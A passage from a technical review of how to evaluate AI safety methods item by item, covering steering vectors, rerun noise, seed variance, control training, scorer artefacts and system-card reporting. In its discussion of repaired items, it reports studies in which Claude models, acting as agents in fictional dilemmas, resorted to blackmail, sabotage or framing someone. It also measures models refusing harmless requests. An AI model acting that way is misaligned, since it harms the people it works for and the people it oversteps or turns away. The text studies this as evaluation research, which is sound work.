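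The strongest recent test is Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, which covers six newer models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families and 38 datasets, seven of them about safety. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio:

$$\text{SNR} = \frac{\lVert v\rVert^2}{\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma^+) + \mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma^-)}.$$

The ratio divides the squared length of the steering vector by the total variance of the activations within the trait-showing answers plus that within the others. Depending on the model, it correlated with the average slope at 0.69 to 0.82, and the cosine measure correlated almost as strongly. In artificial data with a known true direction, vectors with a high ratio were also close to that direction. The study does not establish that separation causes steering to work, and all its questions were multiple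 choice.

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) tests a different predictor, which is how often the right answer already ranks first when a middle layer's activations are read as if they were the model's final ones. Its correlation with the steering effect was between 0.86 and 0.91 on five models across 24 sets of factual prompts with matching formats, but it was 0.18 and not significant across prompt sets with different formats. A safety team's prompts are likely to vary in format, so the higher correlations may not apply to them.

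These measures predict how well a whole behaviour will steer, which can save a team from testing a vector that is unlikely to work, but they do not identify which prompts will go wrong. Braun's thesis suggests that those prompts depend heavily on how the developer trained the vector. Behaviours that steered well with one kind of training prompt usually steered well with another, with many correlations above 0.8. Correlations across individual prompts were much more mixed, and some were negative. A team that retrains its vector therefore needs to check again which prompts it pushes the wrong way.

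### Choosing the layer for each prompt

Some prompts that steering pushes the wrong way at one layer may respond properly at another. In *Where to Steer*, Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026) trained a small network to choose the layer from the text of the prompt, using 13 of the same datasets and the same two models. They also tested full-sentence answers, which they scored by adding up the log-probabilities the model gave to the words of a prewritten good answer and subtracting the total for a bad one.

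The table gives the share of prompts whose slope was not positive.

| Test | Llama 2, one layer | Llama 2, layer chosen per prompt | Qwen 1.5, one layer | Qwen 1.5, layer chosen per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 25% | 15% | 17% | 15% |
| Multiple choice, user's message denies the trait | 30% | 26% | 31% | 29% |
| Full answers, truthfulness | 36% | 35% | 38% | 33% |
| Full answers, safety | 52% | 44% | 33% | 31% |

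Choosing the layer helped in every row, but often only slightly. With the ordinary method, telling Qwen in the user's message that it lacked the trait nearly doubled the share of prompts that steering pushed the wrong way. This matters for safety because developers want steering to work even when the rest of the prompt works against it.

Qwen's average result on safety is misleading. The mean slope with one layer was 5.0, far higher than in the multiple-choice tests, yet steering pushed a third of the prompts the wrong way. The mean is so high partly because the scoring adds up log-probabilities, which gives long answers more influence. A vector that made every word slightly more likely would favour the longer answer. Gadgil and colleagues report that their method also improved on a single fixed layer in Qwen3-32B, a newer and larger model, though still small by current standards.

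### Text that the model writes itself

Scoring prewritten answers does not show what a steered model would write. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) tested how steering affected the answers written by four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Raj chose the steering layer and strength using multiple-choice questions, then had each model answer 24 prompts per behaviour. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was not told whether the model had been steered, scored how strongly each answer showed the behaviour, from 0 to 4.

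| Behaviour | Steered away | Unsteered | Steered towards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Only sycophancy changed as intended when steered in either direction. Steering towards refusal slightly reduced refusal, although a fall of 0.11 on so few prompts could be chance. Hallucination increased whether the model was steered towards it or away from it. A fitted slope would not show this, because equal rises on both sides of zero cancel out.

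These results show that success on multiple-choice questions is weak evidence about the text a steered model will write. Because they are averages over prompts, we can't tell from them how many individual answers got worse.

### How serious is a wrong-way shift?

In the multiple-choice studies, reversals, where the logit gap falls after the developer adds the vector, are effects of the vector rather than of the answer noise that changes verdicts between reruns. The gap comes directly from the model's calculation, without sampling an answer, so repeating the measurement gives the same value apart from tiny rounding differences.

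A fall in the gap doesn't always change the answer. Suppose steering lowers the gap by 1 on each of two prompts where the desired answer is the one that shows the trait. On a prompt that starts at 4, the probability of the desired answer falls from 98% to 95%. On a prompt that starts at 0.3, it falls from 57% to 33%, and at temperature zero the model switches to the other option. A wrong-way count includes both prompts equally, along with any prompt whose gap fell by only 0.01.

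At temperature zero, steering can make a two-option answer regress only by pushing its gap below zero, so the share of prompts that regress can't exceed the share pushed the wrong way at the strength in use. It could be far smaller, especially if the model was already confident on most prompts. This limit doesn't apply to full-length text, because a small shift early in an answer can change everything that follows.

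Increasing the steering strength is not a good remedy. *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026) reports that about a quarter of prompts resisted steering at standard strengths. A strength of 8 almost always shifted the logits for these prompts, but it often made the text incoherent or off topic.

### Checks before relying on a good average

A team should first measure the paired difference on every prompt at the strength it plans to use, and look at the whole distribution. It should do the same with several random vectors of the same length. Raj's random vectors had an average effect near zero, while the real ones raised the probability of the intended option by 12.4 percentage points on new questions. Random vectors also help explain reversals on single prompts. If the real vector sends 30% of prompts the wrong way but moves them no further than a random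 vector would, the harm is probably a side effect of disturbing the model. Larger reversals suggest that the vector also encodes something unwanted, such as the option letter, which the team could test by swapping the options.

The next check uses text the model writes under realistic system prompts, including ones that conflict with the steering. Answers to the same prompt again vary from run to run, so the team needs several answers per prompt and a rerun of the unsteered model. It should read the prompts that got worse results with steering and look for a common topic or format. If they have one and the pattern holds on new prompts, the team could leave steering off for such prompts.

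The layer and strength also need testing on prompts not used to choose them. Raj selected 55 settings that appeared to lower scores by no more than 3 points on any of three general benchmarks. On new data, 48 still had a clear effect on behaviour, but only 40 of those also stayed within the 3-point limit on all three benchmarks. Accuracy on a separate maths test fell by 10 points on average. A team that checked only the three benchmarks would have missed this fall, although the maths test had only 64 questions and the fall was clear for just 14 of 56 settings.

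## Was it the safety method that changed these items?

Pairing removes the differences between items, but not the other differences between the two runs. Some of these can repair or break items even if the safety method has no effect, including random variation between training runs and changes to the answer format, length limit or scorer. The rerun floor does not detect these effects, because evaluators measure it with all of those factors held fixed.

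### One training run is one draw from many

A *training seed* is the number that determines the random choices made in training, such as the order of the examples. Training with the same recipe but two different seeds gives two different models. Larsen's study used a different kind of seed, which only affected which words a finished model produced.

Xu and colleagues repeated self-training on the model's own correct solutions and on its most common answers, with three seeds for each. These are the counts on the same 175 problems.

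| Training data | Run | Problems gained | Problems lost | Lost per problem gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions | 1 | 27 | 19 | 0.70 |
| | 2 | 23 | 17 | 0.74 |
| | 3 | 22 | 10 | 0.45 |
| Most common answers | 1 | 20 | 11 | 0.55 |
| | 2 | 19 | 29 | 1.53 |
| | 3 | 18 | 24 | 1.33 |

Training on the most common answers looked like the gentler method in the first run, but in the other two runs it destroyed more than it created. A confidence interval from a single run doesn't capture this variation between runs, because it only accounts for the choice of problems. For the first run on the full problem set, the 95% interval for the ratio was 0.46 to 0.79, about a third as wide as the spread between seeds.

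To make a claim about a method, an evaluator has to treat the training runs as a sample too. With correct solutions, accuracy rose by 5.6, 5.6 and 6.9 points in the three runs, which gives a 95% t interval of 4.2 to 7.9 points. With the most common answers, it changed by +4.0, −2.8 and −1.0 points, which gives an interval of −8.7 to +8.8. The three runs show that the first method improves accuracy, but many more would be needed to tell whether the second raises or lowers it.

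More test items would not fix this. If the aggregate change has a standard deviation of $\sigma_{\text{run}}$ between training runs, $R$ runs contribute $\sigma_{\text{run}}^2/R$ to the variance of the estimate, whatever the number of items. Case A had a 4-point improvement with a paired standard error of 0.9 points. If $\sigma_{\text{run}}$ were 3 points, the standard error for a claim about the recipe based on one run would be 3.1 points, and the result would no longer be significant. The improvement would still be good evidence about that particular trained model, which may be all a company about to release it needs.

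Safety scores also vary between seeds. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, trained two small open models on harmless instructions, five times per setting, and tested them on 440 unsafe requests. In the most extreme case, the model from one seed fulfilled 73% of the requests and the model from another fulfilled 82%, a gap of about 40 requests. Some of that gap is answer noise, because the models answered at a temperature of 0.7.

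Some measures are more stable. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) trained a model to reason in Greek. Accuracy varied by 7.7 points across three seeds, more than the effect of any change to the data or recipe in the study, and this overturned five conclusions already in the draft. Yet all three models reasoned in Greek every time, at nearly the same length. A safety method's effect on the behaviour it targets may be similarly steady while its side effects on other items vary between runs, but only repeated training can show that. Fixing the seed does not guarantee identical runs. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) cites several studies in which runs diverged even with every seed fixed, partly because of tiny differences in hardware arithmetic.

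Suppose that in case B a second training run also causes regressions on 50 of the 400 initially safe prompts. If the two sets of regressions are unrelated, about six prompts (50 × 50/400) will be in both. An overlap of 30 would mean that there is a systematic cause, though not necessarily the safety data. Some prompts may be so borderline that almost any further training would make the model respond unsafely to them.

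### A control trained on neutral data

To find out, the evaluator can train another copy of the original model for equally long on data that has nothing to do with safety. Write $c_i$ for this control model's unsafe rate on item $i$. Subtracting the control's paired difference from the safety-trained model's gives

$$(a_i - b_i) - (c_i - b_i) = a_i - c_i.$$

The score before training cancels out, so the control model replaces the unmodified one, and all the earlier tests and plots apply to $a_i$ and $c_i$. Both versions need several seeds.

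This control matters because harmless training made the model substantially more willing to fulfil unsafe requests in every setting that Fraser and colleagues tried. If a safety method were mixed into such training and the unsafe rate stayed level, a before-and-after comparison would show no benefit, even though the method might have prevented a large rise.

The result also depends on which neutral data the control is trained on. Fraser and colleagues kept the training questions but replaced the answers with ones the small Llama model had written itself. With the same software and training settings, the model became only slightly more harmful than the original, and far less harmful than when it was trained on the datasets' own answers. So the damage came mostly from new content or a new writing style rather than from the mechanics of training. A safety method would look much better compared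 with a control trained on the datasets' own answers than with one trained on the model's. The fairest control data probably resemble the safety data in length, format and style, and differ only in subject.

The amount of training data has to match too. Xu and colleagues first compared two training methods as originally designed, but one kept 50 examples per round and the other kept 247, so they reran both on the same stream of problems with about 250 examples each.

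In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic used a simpler control. They trained one model on 14 million tokens (words or word fragments) of stories about well-behaved AIs and then on ordinary chat transcripts. The control received only the same chat training, so it had less training overall. A control that was also trained on 14 million tokens of unrelated stories would separate the effect of the moral content from the effect of the extra training.

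### Changes in format and scoring

Gringras tested the effect of question format using 220 items in both multiple-choice and open-ended form. The open-ended versions scored 4.8 points higher on social bias, 5.7 higher on common misconceptions and 19.6 higher on resistance to sycophancy, but 9.2 lower on a general knowledge test. The format also changed which model scored highest on resistance to sycophancy, from GPT-5.2 in multiple choice (57.1%, against 42.1% for Claude Opus 4.6) to Opus in open-ended form (75.0%, against 60.0% for GPT-5.2). A program scored the multiple-choice answers and a judge model scored the open-ended ones, so the gaps combine the effects of format and scorer.

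A safety method can change an item's format without the evaluator intending it. In a map-reduce scaffold, for example, the calls that answered sub-questions rarely received the answer options. On 200 of the multiple-choice items, Opus gave 189 safe answers directly and 157 through the scaffold. When Gringras put the options back into every call, the count rose to 186, so most of the drop came from the missing options. The same change recovered 12 of the 30 answers that GPT-5.2 had lost and, on balance, none of the 15 that Llama 4 had lost. A plot of the original results would not have distinguished these cases.

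Scores can also reflect a response's style instead of its safety. An earlier version of Gringras's study detected refusals by searching for keywords. The results agreed poorly with those of the judge model that later replaced the search (Cohen's kappa was 0.35 over 11,622 responses). The keyword search would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings. With the judge model, an apparent 14.2-point softening of DeepSeek's boundaries became a 3.6-point change in the other direction, and an apparent leak of information between calls fell from 39.3% to 4.4%. Gringras attributes these differences to the keyword search wrongly counting wordy reasoning as partial compliance.

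Any safety method that changes how a model phrases its refusals could cause the same problem. The refusal test that Xu and colleagues used counts a refusal only if a stock phrase appears in the first 400 characters. A model that learned to change the subject politely would seem less safe than before, a limitation of the test that Xu and colleagues acknowledge.

The best protection is to save all the raw answers and score both runs together, with the same scorer, in random order. A human or model scorer should not be able to tell which version wrote each answer. Gringras removed traces of the scaffold from the responses before the judge saw them. Someone should also read a sample of answers next to their scores, which is how Gringras found that a faulty search pattern had produced a spurious 48-point gap.

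### Answers with no verdict

Sometimes the scorer cannot find an answer. This happened on 5.7% of Opus's multiple-choice items under map-reduce, compared with 0.3% when Opus answered directly. Gringras counted these items as unsafe, which gave a loss of 14.7 points. Leaving them out reduced the loss to 10.7 points. For Gemini with the ReAct scaffold, leaving them out turned a loss of 1.6 points into a gain of 0.6.

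Whether to count an unusable answer as a failure or drop it depends on what the test is meant to measure. A company whose software needs a usable answer should count a missing one as a failure, but a garbled reply to a question about social bias shouldn't be counted as biased. Dropping unusable answers can skew the comparison, because the model may fail to answer mainly on the hard items, and the two averages then cover different sets of questions. A paired analysis that drops an item has to drop it from both runs.

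Analysts can often show that the choice of how to score unreadable answers doesn't matter. If all of Opus's unreadable map-reduce answers had been safe, the loss would still have been 9 points, so its score declines under any rule. For Gemini, it is unclear from the data whether safety rose or fell. A before-and-after table can include a row and column for "no verdict", so that readers can see how many of the regressed items are unreadable rather than unsafe.

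Length limits cause a less visible version of this problem. Xu and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B on solutions from a larger model that wrote longer answers. The student's answers became longer too, and the share that hit the token limit rose from 16.5% to 65.3%. The scorer marked these cut-off answers wrong because they had no final result. On the 1,163-problem set, the student appeared to lose 177 problems and gain 161, which made this look like the most destructive of the methods tested. Among answers that finished, its accuracy rose from 65.6% to 84.5%, compared with a rise from 65.5% to 70.2% for the model trained on its own correct solutions. The 84.5% is probably too high, since answers to easy problems are more likely to finish, but the method still worked well, which the token limit had hidden.

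On safety items, the error could easily go in the opposite direction. Refusals are short and nearly always finish, but a long harmful answer may be cut off before its most dangerous part. A method that made the model wordier could appear to make it safer. The evaluator should record the share of cut-off answers in each run and raise the length limit if the shares differ.

### From changed items to a cause

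Once the two runs are comparable, the evaluator will want to know what the changed items have in common. In case B, 12 of the 50 regressed prompts (24%) might mention medication. Whether that is a pattern depends on how many of the 400 prompts that started safe mention it. If 96 do, the share is also 24%, so prompts that mention medication were no more likely to regress than the rest.

Testing many categories produces false alarms, just as testing many items does. The benchmark that Fraser and colleagues used has 44 categories of ten prompts each, so tests at the 5% level would have a 90% chance of flagging at least one category even if the method did nothing. Exact tests on ten prompts would give fewer false alarms but would also miss most real effects. Themes that someone thinks up while reading the results are worse, because nobody can count the other themes that person would have accepted.

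The evaluator should choose the groups before seeing any results, as with the colours on a scatter plot. Otherwise, the evaluator can look for themes in one half of the items and test them on the other half or, better still, on new items written to fit the suspected theme.

The test should also compare the groups with each other. Suppose a method lowers the unsafe rate by 6 points on privacy prompts and by 3 points on fraud prompts, with a standard error of 2.5 points for each. Only the privacy change is significant, but the two changes differ by 3 points, with a standard error of 3.5 points. The data therefore give no good reason to think that the effects differ, or to report that the method works for privacy but not for fraud.

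Grouping items by the new model's answers is misleading, and splitting the items or adding more of them does not help. Suppose an unchanged model is run twice on 200 prompts, each with an unsafe rate of 50%. On the second run, it gives 100 safe answers and 100 unsafe ones, and 80 of the safe answers and 10 of the unsafe ones mention the law.

| Second answer | Prompts | Unsafe before | Unsafe after | Change |
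|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions the law | 90 | 50% | 11% | −39 points |
| Does not | 110 | 50% | 82% | +32 points |

Nothing changed, but the model appears to have become much safer on the items where it mentioned the law. Mentioning the law is part of a safe answer, so grouping items this way sorts them by their outcome. The same objection applies to Gringras's sycophancy result, which grouped items by whether the model repeated the user's views. Groups should be based on the text of the prompts or on a separate run of the unmodified model.

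Gringras's result on social bias is a better starting point for an explanation. The benchmark's designers had labelled which questions have an answer in the passage long before the experiment, so the new answers could not influence the grouping. The critic lowered scores a lot on those questions and raised them slightly on the rest, which suggested that a model under review for bias switches to answering "cannot be determined".

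Gringras tested this with three chains of calls that had the same number of steps and differed only in how forcefully they told the model to look for bias. The mildest chain changed accuracy by less than 4 points in every model. The most forceful chain lowered it in all six models, by 2.3 points for Opus and 22.0 for Mistral. The drops were mostly on the questions that had an answer. The instructions therefore matter more than the extra calls, at least for bias. On the misconceptions test, however, the mildest chain alone raised Llama 4's accuracy by about 10 points.

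This is good evidence but not a confirmation. The registered plan called for new questions, but all 300 bias questions had already appeared in the main study. Gringras also did not run the planned significance tests.

### Can anyone predict which items will regress?

A good explanation of regressions should predict new ones. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) looked for signals that predict regressions when a developer replaces an open model with its successor. They mainly studied five updates within model families, on six tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming. They measured success by *AUROC*, the probability that a signal ranks a randomly chosen regressed item as riskier than a randomly chosen item that did not regress, so random guessing scores 0.5.

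On multiple-choice questions, the best signal was low confidence in the new model's answer. On MMLU-Pro, it scored between 0.82 and 0.85 among questions that the old model had answered correctly, but only between 0.59 and 0.63 over all questions. This is probably because low confidence indicates an error, and an error is a regression only if the old model was right. Over all questions, low confidence also picks out those that both models get wrong.

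The old model's low confidence predicted which items would flip fairly well on MMLU-Pro (0.74 to 0.84), which fits the idea that borderline items flip most easily. On one programming test, it did little better than chance (0.44 to 0.64). On that test and on harder mathematics, comparing the probabilities that the two models assigned to the new model's answer often helped, but the best signal varied from update to update, and combining signals rarely helped.

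Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model. Only one of the three examples they highlight had a clear net gain, of 1.8 points, or about three of 164 programming problems. They had also picked the signal after seeing the results. Going back to the old model also undoes repairs. In case B, sending back 50 prompts at random would remove five regressions and undo seven repairs, so a signal has to be much better at finding regressions than repairs before it is worth using. Nobody seems to have run this test on safety items, where the old model's failures may be the reason for the update.

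### Repaired items that resemble the training data

Even if a safety method did fix these items, the fix may not extend to others. Kutasov and colleagues studied fictional dilemmas in which Claude, acting as an agent, could reach its goal by blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of these tests. The researchers generated thousands of similar dilemmas and trained the model on answers in which it behaved well.

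| Training data | Misbehaviour on the dilemmas |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour with ethical reasoning | about 3% |
| The same approach with about three times as much data | about 1% |

A scatter plot for the last version would show almost every unsafe item repaired. Yet training on similar dilemmas did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, which put the model in other kinds of situation. The training caused the repairs, but not by making the model better behaved overall.

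Another dataset matched that improvement with 3 million tokens instead of about 85 million. Its examples are quite unlike the test, because Claude advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma rather than facing the dilemma itself with tools to act. The model trained on this dataset also did better on an older version of the audit. The two models therefore behaved differently elsewhere despite scoring nearly the same on the dilemmas, and analyzing the dilemmas alone could not have revealed that difference.

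Released models show a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on dilemmas like those in the test, almost never blackmails anyone in the test. But in situations far from its training data, it misbehaves much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which did not have that training. An evaluator should therefore mark which items resemble the method's training data before running the comparison, and include enough items that don't to measure the paired differences for each group separately.

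## What should be reported, and how should it bear on a decision to deploy?

After an evaluator has run the method, the reruns and the controls, a short table holds most of what the evaluator needs to publish and what a developer needs to decide whether to release the modified model.

### A minimal report

The table for case B might look like this. The unsafe rates, the interval and the counts for harmful prompts come from the 500-prompt example. The other entries are invented.

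| Entry | Case B |
|---|---|
| Items | 500 harmful and 500 harmless prompts, each from a different template |
| Answers per item | One before, one after |
| Unsafe rate on harmful prompts | 20% before, 16% after |
| Paired change | −4.0 points (95% interval −8.3 to +0.3) |
| Changed items | 70 repaired, 50 regressed |
| Unchanged items | 30 always unsafe, 350 always safe |
| Rerun floor, average of three reruns | 20 repaired, 20 regressed |
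| What a person found in the 50 regressions | 3 serious, 39 mild, 8 judge errors |
| Refusals of harmless prompts | 5% before, 9% after (30 newly refused, 10 newly answered) |

Given the floor, an unchanged model would have regressed on about 20 prompts, so roughly 30 of the 50 regressions need another explanation.

Reading the regressions shows how bad they are, but not which ones happened by chance. To find that out, the evaluator can sample 20 new answers per version to each of the 50 prompts, or 2,000 answers in total. Someone should also read the repaired prompts, because judge errors and trivial cases occur there too, and discounting them only among the regressions would bias the comparison.

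The report should include the scatter plot and its noise band if each prompt has several answers, or the counts instead if each has only one. It should also state the judge, the temperature, the length limit and the share of answers that had no verdict.

### How this compares with existing advice

Miller suggests a table with one row per benchmark, giving the difference between two models, its paired standard error, the 95% interval and the correlation between the two sets of scores. The row for case B would show a difference of −4.0 points, a standard error of 2.2 points, an interval of −8.3 to +0.3 and a correlation of 0.19. Case A would have a correlation of 0.87, so an attentive reader could tell the two cases apart.

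The table has no column for repaired and regressed items, but a reader can often work them out. With one verdict per item, every changed item contributes 1 to the sum of squared differences, so

$$\text{churn} \approx N \times \mathrm{SE}_{\text{paired}}^2 + (\text{aggregate change})^2.$$

For case B, the share of prompts that changed is 500 × 0.0218² + 0.04², or 24%, which is 120 prompts. The net change is 20, so 70 were repairs and 50 were regressions. The calculation fails if each prompt's score is an average of several answers or if the standard error is clustered, and rounding can shift the result by a few prompts, so it is better to report the counts directly.

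Software for paired comparisons tends to report only summary statistics. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) describes Inspect Evals, a collection of more than 70 tests that run on software from the UK AI Security Institute. The paper's paired analysis produces a mean difference, a standard error and a 95% interval.

Wang asks leaderboard maintainers to release the result for every question, ideally with several answers per question, so that outsiders can measure the noise themselves. Question-level results are already available for several leading benchmarks, and Wang's measurements depended on them. With these results, anyone could fill in the counts and draw the plot, although measuring the rerun floor would still require several answers per question from the unmodified model.

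### What recent system cards publish

Developers usually publish safety results in a system card or model card, a document released with the model. Three cards from September 2026 show that current practice is far from item-level reporting.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two sets of safeguards, reports separate tests for harmful and harmless requests. Without a system prompt, the model gave harmless responses to 94.67% of harmful requests (±0.73 points), compared with 97.09% (±0.20) for the earlier Mythos 5. The tables do not show how many responses improved and how many got worse. If both models received the same requests and each response had one verdict, between 2.4% and 5.3% of the requests must have received a harmless response from Mythos 5 and a harmful one from the newer model.

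According to the card, most of the gap between the new model and another recent one, Opus 5, came from requests about illegal drugs. The model tended to refuse the explicit request and then give related practical detail, such as how to make an injection safer. Anthropic notes that its grading was deliberately strict and that many of the flagged answers discouraged drug use. A count of regressions would omit this information about severity.

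OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a test that is paired by design. OpenAI simulated how the new model would handle more than 54,000 coding tasks from its own staff. On a matched set, Astra received about 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a net figure, so readers can't tell from it how many tasks led to a serious flag for Astra but not for Sol.

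Other tests in the same card are poorly suited to counting regressions. OpenAI built its main benchmarks from conversations that its existing models handled badly, and its fixed set of jailbreaks from prompts written to defeat earlier GPT models. Selecting old failures leaves few prompts that started out safe and could get worse, and it also favors a new model through regression to the mean.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) gives the least detail of the three, listing only the net change from the previous model on each automated safety test. Violations rose by 5.4 percentage points on the multilingual test, which the card calls a slight regression, and unjustified refusals rose by 1.1 points. The card doesn't give the rates for the two models, so violations could have gone from 1% to 6.4% or from 30% to 35.4%. It also gives no confidence interval, so the 1.1-point rise could be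 noise. The card for the previous model, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash*, has the same format and describes a 1.17-point rise in text violations as similar performance. Google DeepMind reviewed flagged answers by hand and found that the losses were overwhelmingly false alarms or not egregious, but it didn't report the number of each, which would have made the finding much more useful.

### Weighing regressions against repairs

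If one regression counts as $w$ repairs, case B's score is $70 - 50w$, which is below case A's 20 when $w$ exceeds 1 and below zero when $w$ exceeds 1.4. Removing the 20 repairs and 20 regressions estimated from the reruns to be noise changes case B's score to $50 - 30w$, which reaches zero when $w$ is about 1.7. This correction is rough because a safety method can also change how noisy the answers are.

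The weight belongs in the significance test as well:

$$z_w = \frac{n_- - w\,n_+}{\sqrt{n_- + w^2 n_+}}.$$

With $w = 1$ this is McNemar's formula, and case B gives 1.83. With $w = 2$, which counts each regression double, it gives −1.83. The same data are therefore as strong evidence of net harm under the second weighting as of net benefit under the first, though neither result reaches the 5% level. At $w = 3$ the value is −3.5, which is clear evidence of net harm. People who agree about the data may still disagree about releasing case B because they weight regressions differently, so the team should settle on $w$ before it sees the counts.

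A single weight is crude when failures differ in severity. If a serious failure counts as much as ten mild ones, the three serious regressions in the table add up to 30, compared with 39 for the mild ones. Calculating a total requires grading the repairs in the same way.

### How many regressions to allow

A developer may prefer a fixed limit, such as "no more than 1% of previously safe prompts may become unsafe". Medical researchers call this a *non-inferiority* test, which has to show that a new treatment is no worse than the old one by more than a stated margin. The upper end of the confidence interval for this percentage has to be below the limit, so few regressions on a small benchmark are not enough.

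Suppose a method causes no regressions among 400 previously safe prompts. If its true regression rate on such prompts is $r$, the probability of seeing none is $(1-r)^{400}$. This probability falls to 5% at $r = 0.75\%$, so the true rate could still be about 0.75%, or 7,500 in a million similar requests. Dividing 3 by the number of prompts gives a quick approximation of this upper limit. Rane uses the same reasoning for a test in which several server settings changed none of 3,380 answers, and puts the upper limit at 0.09%.

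With a 1% limit, a single regression among the 400 prompts would fail the method, because it raises the upper bound to 1.2%. Even a method with a true regression rate of only 0.2% would fail more often than not, since it would have a 45% chance of showing no regressions. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 previously safe prompts, even if none regresses. In case B, 50 of the 400 regressed, which gives an upper bound of about 15.5%.

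These limits would work only if an unchanged model caused no regressions. In the completed table it causes 20, which is enough to exceed a 1% limit, so the limit has to apply to regressions beyond the floor.

### A rule with three outcomes

Rane has built a two-part rule of this kind for changes to the software that serves a model, which are meant to leave the model's behavior unchanged.

1. The 90% interval for the change in accuracy must lie within one point of zero.
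2. Churn must not exceed the rerun floor by more than half a point. The update passes if the upper 95% bound on the excess is at or below that tolerance, fails if the lower bound is above it, and is inconclusive otherwise.

An update fails if it fails either part of the rule. The rule rejected one setting that stores the model's working memory at lower precision. Compared with a reference run, the setting made 63 wrong answers right and 61 right answers wrong, so accuracy hardly changed and it passed the first part. But it changed about twice as many verdicts as a rerun did, so it failed the second. Of seven settings that should be harmless, two passed and five were inconclusive, even with 3,380 items.

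A team would have to change this rule before using it for safety methods. The first part should require the unsafe rate to improve, not just stay the same. The second part should limit only regressions instead of total churn, because a safety method is supposed to repair prompts. Rane graded every answer by exact rules and warns that tasks with a judge may behave differently, so the reruns need a fresh judging pass. A serious regression that persists in fresh answers should block release regardless of the totals.

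Case B would narrowly pass the revised first part, because the 90% interval for the change runs from −7.6 to −0.4 points. It would fail the second part if the limit were 1 point, because 12.5% of the previously safe prompts regressed, compared with 5% in the reruns, and the lower bound on that excess is about 4 points. Even a method that caused no extra regressions would usually get an inconclusive result, since with 400 prompts and this much noise its upper bound would typically be about 2 points. The evaluator would need more prompts, or several answers to each. Treating an inconclusive result as a pass would reward teams for running small tests.

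A strict limit on regressions can also keep a worse model in use. Rejecting case B leaves 100 prompts with unsafe answers instead of 80. A limit of 1 point allows four regressions beyond the floor. A team that would turn down about 50 real repairs because of a fifth regression is treating a regression as at least ten times as bad as a repair is good. That weight may be right for help with weapons, but it is hard to defend for mild insults. Any team that sets a limit should work out the weight it implies.

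### Harmless prompts as a second paired set

A report should give the same paired counts for unjustified refusals as for unsafe answers. In the completed table, the model with the method refused 30 harmless prompts that it had answered without it, and answered 10 that it had refused. The 4-point rise in refusals has a 95% interval of 1.5 to 6.5 points, so the evidence that case B made the model less helpful is stronger than the evidence that it made the model safer.

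Pooling the two sets would hide this. The model handled 80% of harmful prompts and 95% of harmless ones correctly before the method was applied, and 84% and 91% afterwards, so the combined score is 87.5% both times.

In a real example from Anthropic's card, the safety method is the system prompt of its consumer app, claude.ai. With that prompt, harmless responses to harmful requests rose from 94.67% to 99.53%, and refusals of harmless requests rose from zero to 0.34%. If each request received one verdict, at most 0.47% of the harmful requests can have regressed, so the averages rule out a case like B. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on the mix of requests. If people send 14 harmless requests on sensitive subjects for every harmful one, the prompt causes about one extra refusal for each unsafe answer it prevents. Most people would probably accept that, since an unjustified refusal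 usually does much less damage than an unsafe answer. This calculation requires separate results for harmful and harmless requests.

The two sets can also show that there was no tradeoff. In Google DeepMind's card, multilingual violations and unjustified refusals both rose, so the extra violations did not come with greater helpfulness on borderline prompts.

### Objections to item-level results

Outsiders can check the statistics without seeing the prompts. Published prompts can end up in training data, and those that defeat a model can help people misuse it. Outsiders could recalculate every count and interval from a file that lists each item's anonymous label, category and template, and its number of unsafe answers before and after the intervention. They could not read the regressions or check the judge without the text, so an independent evaluator would still need access to the full prompts.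 Abbas and colleagues propose a central, trusted procedure for using private test sets, and a shared database of evaluation results that records the source of each result. They warn that errors in a central collection could spread to everyone who relies on it.

People who see a list of changed items may also be tempted to invent explanations for the changes. The safeguards described earlier also apply here, namely a rerun floor, categories chosen in advance and a test on new prompts. Withholding the items would not remove the temptation, because system cards already describe patterns that reviewers noticed in transcripts. A reader who gets those examples without counts cannot tell whether a pattern covers three prompts or three hundred.

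The expense of generating answers is a more serious obstacle. Drawing 20 answers to each of 500 prompts from two versions takes 20,000 answers, and agent tasks are far more expensive than single replies. The benefit of extra answers per prompt shrinks quickly. In an example from Miller with questions of evenly spread difficulty, two answers per question cut the variance of a model's average score by a third, four cut it by half, and no number can cut it by more than two thirds. Abbas and colleagues choose the number by running a pilot of 100 items with ten answers to each. Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to reduce the noise, unless the aim is to study the model at that temperature, because doing so changes the behaviour being measured.

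A two-stage test also saves money. The evaluator draws one answer per prompt from each version, then draws 20 fresh answers from each version for the prompts whose verdict changed. In case B, this takes 5,800 answers instead of 20,000. The test separates real regressions from chance ones well enough, but it misses many prompts whose unsafe rate changed. A prompt whose unsafe rate rose from zero to 30% would reach the second stage only 30% of the time.

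Testing only a random sample of the benchmark is riskier. Contributors to Inspect Evals often check that a new test works by running it on 10% to 20% of the data or spending at most $100. Abbas and colleagues acknowledge that this can miss rare but important cases. If three of 500 prompts have serious regressions, a 10% sample misses all three 73% of the time.

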